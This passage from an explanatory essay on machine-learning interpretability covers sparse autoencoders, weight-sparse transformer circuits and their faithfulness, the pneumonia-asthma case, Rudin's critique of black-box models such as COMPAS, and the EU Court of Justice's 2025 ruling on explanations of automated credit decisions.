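Many latents barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also looked for those most useful for steering. They measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and kept the latents that caused large changes. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 across the three models, still far below the maximum of 2. They report that the link between descriptions and usefulness then disappeared, and could even become negative (tau = −0.069, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07).

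That second tau doesn't quite support their conclusion, because it compares description scores with the *percentage improvement* from selecting latents, not with how well the selected latents steer. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second steers better both before and after, but its improvement is 100 percent, compared with 200 percent for the first. If the second also had better descriptions, this pair would count against the link, even though the autoencoder with better descriptions steers better. The result shows that description scores don't predict which autoencoders benefit most from selection, but it doesn't show whether they predict how well the selected latents steer.

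### Networks trained to have few connections

Sparse autoencoders try to simplify a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained simpler networks from the start. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

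They then looked for the smallest part of each network, or **circuit**, that could do each of 20 tasks. Each task was a choice between two answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node (a neuron, or a channel that carries information between layers) an on-off switch. They trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while the network still did the task well.

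Turning off a node means fixing its activity at its average over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation. The node still has a typical value, but it no longer carries information about the text. The size of the circuit is the number of edges (nonzero weights between nodes) left. Gao and colleagues averaged sizes across tasks with the geometric mean, so that one large circuit wouldn't dominate. For example, the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

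Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. The circuits could do the task with the rest of the network turned off. Performance fell sharply when the researchers turned off only the circuits, so they were also necessary for the task.

A person can follow the whole quotation-mark circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the network, and this task uses nine of them, so understanding the circuit doesn't reveal everything these parts do.

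With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made a network simpler but worse at predicting code. Larger networks offered a better balance of performance and simplicity, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also have some early results from training a sparse model to imitate a dense one, a method that might let them explain existing models.

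Gao and colleagues treat circuit size only as a proxy for interpretability. They spent about a day studying each of three circuits by hand to check that people could understand them, but they picked circuits that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

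### Circuits that get the right answer in the wrong way

A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. The pruning method could allow this because it selects for any small circuit that does the task. With the other nodes fixed at their average activations, the circuit might reach the answer in a way that the full network doesn't. Turning off the circuit in the full network shows that its nodes matter for the task, but they could play a different role there than in the pruned circuit.

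*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a similar problem in a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew. Cross-layer transcoders are trained to replace parts of a network so that researchers can trace how it reaches an answer. The network worked in several sequential steps, but the transcoder could represent these as several one-step calculations added together. Its explanation predicted the right outputs but left out the intermediate steps.

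This matters to someone who plans to change one of the steps, or to use the explanation for inputs where the shortcut and the real calculation might give different results. It may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the network will output.

### Predictions about new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar kinds of data but diverge from it when the inputs change. They trained transformers on controlled tasks, including matching brackets and completing code. They simplified the transformers' internal activity, for example by keeping only the directions in which it varied most or by grouping similar values. They compared each simplified version with the original on familiar kinds of data and on data that differed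 systematically from the training examples.

The simplified versions were consistently less faithful on the new data. In some cases the original model handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed. In others the simplified version did better, which is also a failure of explanation, because someone relying on it would expect correct answers where the original model makes mistakes.

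*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of how simplification can go wrong. A network had learned to recognize an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activity varied most, it still recognized the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to beat chance on the hard feature. The simplified version would therefore seem accurate in any test that needed only the easy feature.

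Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that a model would fail on inputs unlike those they had used to find the circuit. The circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far. If the average is above a threshold, the model uses two closing brackets; otherwise it uses one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so in a ten-token text the average is 0.2, and the model correctly uses two closing brackets. In a 40-token text the average is only 0.05, so the model wrongly uses one.

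The researchers predicted from the circuit that the model would make this mistake on long lists, and the full, unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability made it too. The correct prediction is evidence that the circuit captures something about how the full model counts brackets, but this is only one circuit, and people had to study it closely before they could make the prediction.

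## Evidence from practice: medicine, public policy and the courts

In most of the experiments with people, researchers knew where the model was wrong and tested whether participants noticed. Hospitals and courts don't know in advance where a model is wrong. The main practical argument for readable models is that they can reveal errors nobody was looking for. The best-known example is a study of pneumonia.

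### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large medical project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor.

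The researchers also tried a program that learns readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the program's rules was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have denied asthmatics the care that lowered their risk.

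The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. But they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

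Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. The model had one term for each fact and ten more for pairs of facts. Each term adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score, and the total gives the probability of death:

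probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Asthma is a yes-or-no fact, so its graph has only two levels, and the level for patients with asthma is lower. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.3 from the score (the paper's text doesn't give the exact figure). A patient whose score would otherwise be −2.2, a risk of about 10 percent, then has a score of −2.5, a predicted risk of about 7.6 percent. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can see from this graph alone that something is wrong.

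The problem did not show up in the accuracy figures. The table shows each model's AUC on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
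| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The test patients came from the same data as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had usually gone to intensive care too. Suppose 5 percent of them died, but 20 percent would have died if they had stayed at home. A model that predicts 20 percent would be more useful for deciding whom to admit, but it would do worse on the test than a model that predicts 5 percent.

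Whether the asthma term is a mistake therefore depends on what the model is for. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict which patients will die under the care they actually receive, and the asthma term helps with that.

### What else the graphs revealed

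To repair the model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues set each term to average zero across the training patients, so that deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. But deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect of treatment, because wheezing and chronic lung disease have their own terms, and many patients with asthma may have those too.

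Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as with asthma but said the terms needed further investigation. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-learning program of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns at the time. The data did contain other dangerous patterns, which supports the earlier decision not to trust the neural networks. The rules had revealed only one of the problems, so reading one model isn't a complete check on the data.

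The graph for heart rate exposed a different kind of problem. It was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, so the researchers checked the data. They found no patients with a recorded heart rate in that range, and 91 percent of heart rates were recorded as zero. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero. A hospital that entered a healthy patient's actual heart rate, such as 80, would be giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

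Someone could have found the asthma problem in a neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes and checking whether the predicted risk fell, but only if they had thought to test asthma. A doctor who reads the additive model doesn't have to guess where to look, but still needs medical knowledge to tell which patterns are suspicious. The study is evidence that experts can find errors by reading a model, but it didn't test whether patients did better when hospitals used the repaired model.

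The advantage shrinks as the model grows. For the second task, Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 facts about each patient, and their model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to go through in the paper. They showed the six terms that most raised each of three patients' risk. One patient had a 93 percent predicted chance of returning to the hospital, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the past year and 40 in total. The explanation makes sense, but reading a few such cases wouldn't reveal a dangerous term that mattered only to other patients. Caruana and colleagues still say that people can fully understand the model's predictions, both for single patients and overall. This claim is convincing for the pneumonia model, which has 56 terms, but doubtful for a model with thousands.

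### Whether readable models are less accurate

The additive models lost little or no accuracy by being readable. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is common. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. Her claim is mainly about data in which every input already has a meaning, such as a person's age or number of arrests. On such data, she says, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

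Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with these rules, which a program called CORELS learned from data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
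3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of each kind of error. To find the rules, CORELS minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if this reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

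A model that needs less information also leaves fewer chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, but Rudin suspects that many may not know it is left out.

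Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if the company published it. Her comparison therefore shows that three rules can match a secret score, but not that they can match the best complex model. For evidence on complex models, she relies on other studies, which found that simple and complex methods predict new arrests about equally well. Even if two models make similar errors, neither may be accurate enough to decide whether someone goes to prison.

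Rudin also describes her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and train again, which improved accuracy more than switching methods did. The team's most accurate models in the end were simple. The data were unusually messy, with some records going back to the 1890s, so a team with clean data might gain less from this.

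In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica discusses a quick way to judge whether a simple model is likely to be good enough. Researchers fit several kinds of model to the same data. If many are about as accurate as the best one, there are probably other accurate models the researchers haven't tried, and some of those may be simple. A commenter who predicts the fire risk of individual electricity poles reports that logistic regression did just as well as more complex methods.

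When an organization uses a black box, it often supplies a separate explanation, which Rudin thinks can be worse than none. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores, found that it gave weight to a person's race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, in a way that a linear model can't capture. Because both are correlated with race, the linear model could predict the scores fairly well while being wrong about how COMPAS produced them. A defendant who relied on it would challenge the use of race when the real problem might be an error in the record of past arrests.

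### Medical images

Much medical data consists of images, and a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks recognize images far more accurately than older methods. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) therefore distinguishes two versions of her proposal. The strong version replaces the network with a model such as a decision tree or regression, while the moderate version keeps the network but builds in parts that people can interpret. Grote doubts that trees or regressions can equal the best networks in diagnosing disease from images, and he defends the moderate version.

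Grote's example is a network by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues that predicts whether a lump in a mammogram is cancerous. It compares the lump with typical examples from its training images, in which radiologists had marked the edges of the lumps. A radiologist can look at the example the network used and decide whether the two lumps are alike. The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the network's was about 0.07 lower. Grote points out that nobody knows how well an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, so the study doesn't show how much the readable design reduced accuracy. It also doesn't show whether radiologists make fewer mistakes with the network's help.

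Grote still prefers interpretable models in medicine, because test accuracy often fails to carry over to new hospitals. He mentions networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 accurately from chest X-rays, but many relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Another network outperformed expert eye doctors during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images taken in a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was so poor. He admits that his preference rests on the evidence so far, and that a new kind of network could change it.

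Other philosophers, such as London, think doctors should judge these models as they judge drugs, by running clinical trials, since doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work. Grote replies that a drug's effects usually carry over to other hospitals better than a model's accuracy does. The pneumonia case also suggests reading the model before running a trial. A trial would have counted actual deaths, so it could have exposed the asthma problem that the accuracy figures didn't show, but perhaps only after some patients had died at home. Reading the model could expose such a problem without putting patients at risk. It can't replace the trial, though, because a model with no suspicious terms may still fail to help patients.

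### Experts who misread simple models

Reading a model only helps if people read it correctly, and even experts often don't. Soyer and Hogarth (2012, cited by Dubova and colleagues) showed 257 academic economists the results of a regression with one input and asked how likely various outcomes were. The economists thought outcomes were much more predictable than the regression implied, mainly because they ignored how far individual cases fall from the line. For example, suppose the apartment formula values one flat at 10,000 dollars more than another, and its errors have a standard deviation of 60,000 dollars. The flat with the lower predicted price will still sell for more about 45 percent of the time. Adding graphs to the statistics didn't help the economists, but those who saw only the graphs did better.

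The economists misjudged real outcomes rather than the model's output. Someone can correctly calculate the formula's price for both flats and still be far too confident about which will sell for more. The study is therefore weak evidence against using prediction to test whether people understand a model, but strong evidence that a simple formula can mislead its users.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two tools. One displays additive models like the one in the pneumonia study, and the other divides a model's output among its inputs. The data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. The doctors and researchers who spotted the asthma problem may therefore not be typical of people who use such graphs at work.

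*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared simple and black-box models on two public-policy problems. The researchers measured the models' accuracy and asked people to anticipate their outputs and name the most important inputs. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, as Rudin would expect, but the simple models weren't reliably easier to understand. They suggest this is partly because more information about a model can confuse people, as the eight-input formula may have done in the apartment experiments.

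Adding to a model can even make it easier to explain. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point to Rudin with an example from political polling. Suppose 60 percent of the people who answer a poll have degrees, but only 40 percent of voters do. If 60 percent of graduates and 45 percent of other voters support a candidate, she gets 54 percent in the raw poll and 51 percent after adjusting for education. The adjusted model has an extra variable, but a pollster can easily justify it, while one who reports the raw figure has to explain why they ignored the surplus of graduates.

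Rudin agreed with him because she thinks what counts as interpretable depends entirely on the field. In her paper, she says that having few variables helps in some fields but not in others. This makes her position more flexible than the three-rule example suggests, but harder to test unless researchers first define "interpretable", as Lipton asks. For instance, the adjusted poll is easier to justify to a critic than the raw percentage, but harder to calculate.

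### What the law requires of an explanation

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. In 2018, Rudin complained that it wasn't clear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered part of her question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

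CK asked how the company had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain facts about her social background equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The explanation was short and in plain words, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the operator would accept her.

A court in Vienna had to decide what more the company had to tell CK, and it appointed an expert, who wanted her to receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

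The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company can't meet this duty just by sending her a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judgment is about complex formulas, so it doesn't rule out explaining a decision with a formula as short as the one for apartments.

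The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check whether the company had the right date for her move and predict what would happen if she applied again in two years, but she couldn't predict the effect of a higher income. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, summarizes the duty as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how, and a single example of a change would cover only part of that.

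Rudin had already argued that, for important decisions, it isn't enough to explain the smallest change that would reverse the outcome. That change may differ from one person to the next, so one applicant's explanation is a poor guide to another's case. Such an explanation also doesn't help anyone take account of facts missing from the company's records, such as a new job. These are good reasons to ask for several examples of changes instead of one.

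The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the real assessment differed from the one the company described to CK, the company has to explain the difference. But an applicant who receives only a short explanation often can't tell whether it is true. If the company objects that the details are trade secrets or involve other people's data, it has to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. So in some cases the applicant can judge only whether an explanation is clear, and the authority or court has to check whether it is faithful. The Court also ruled that Austrian law could not generally deny people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

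The judgment settles what companies must tell applicants, but applicants may not understand it. A regulator could check this with a version of Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, in which people read one applicant's explanation and then predict whether the company's system would accept that applicant if their income or address were different.
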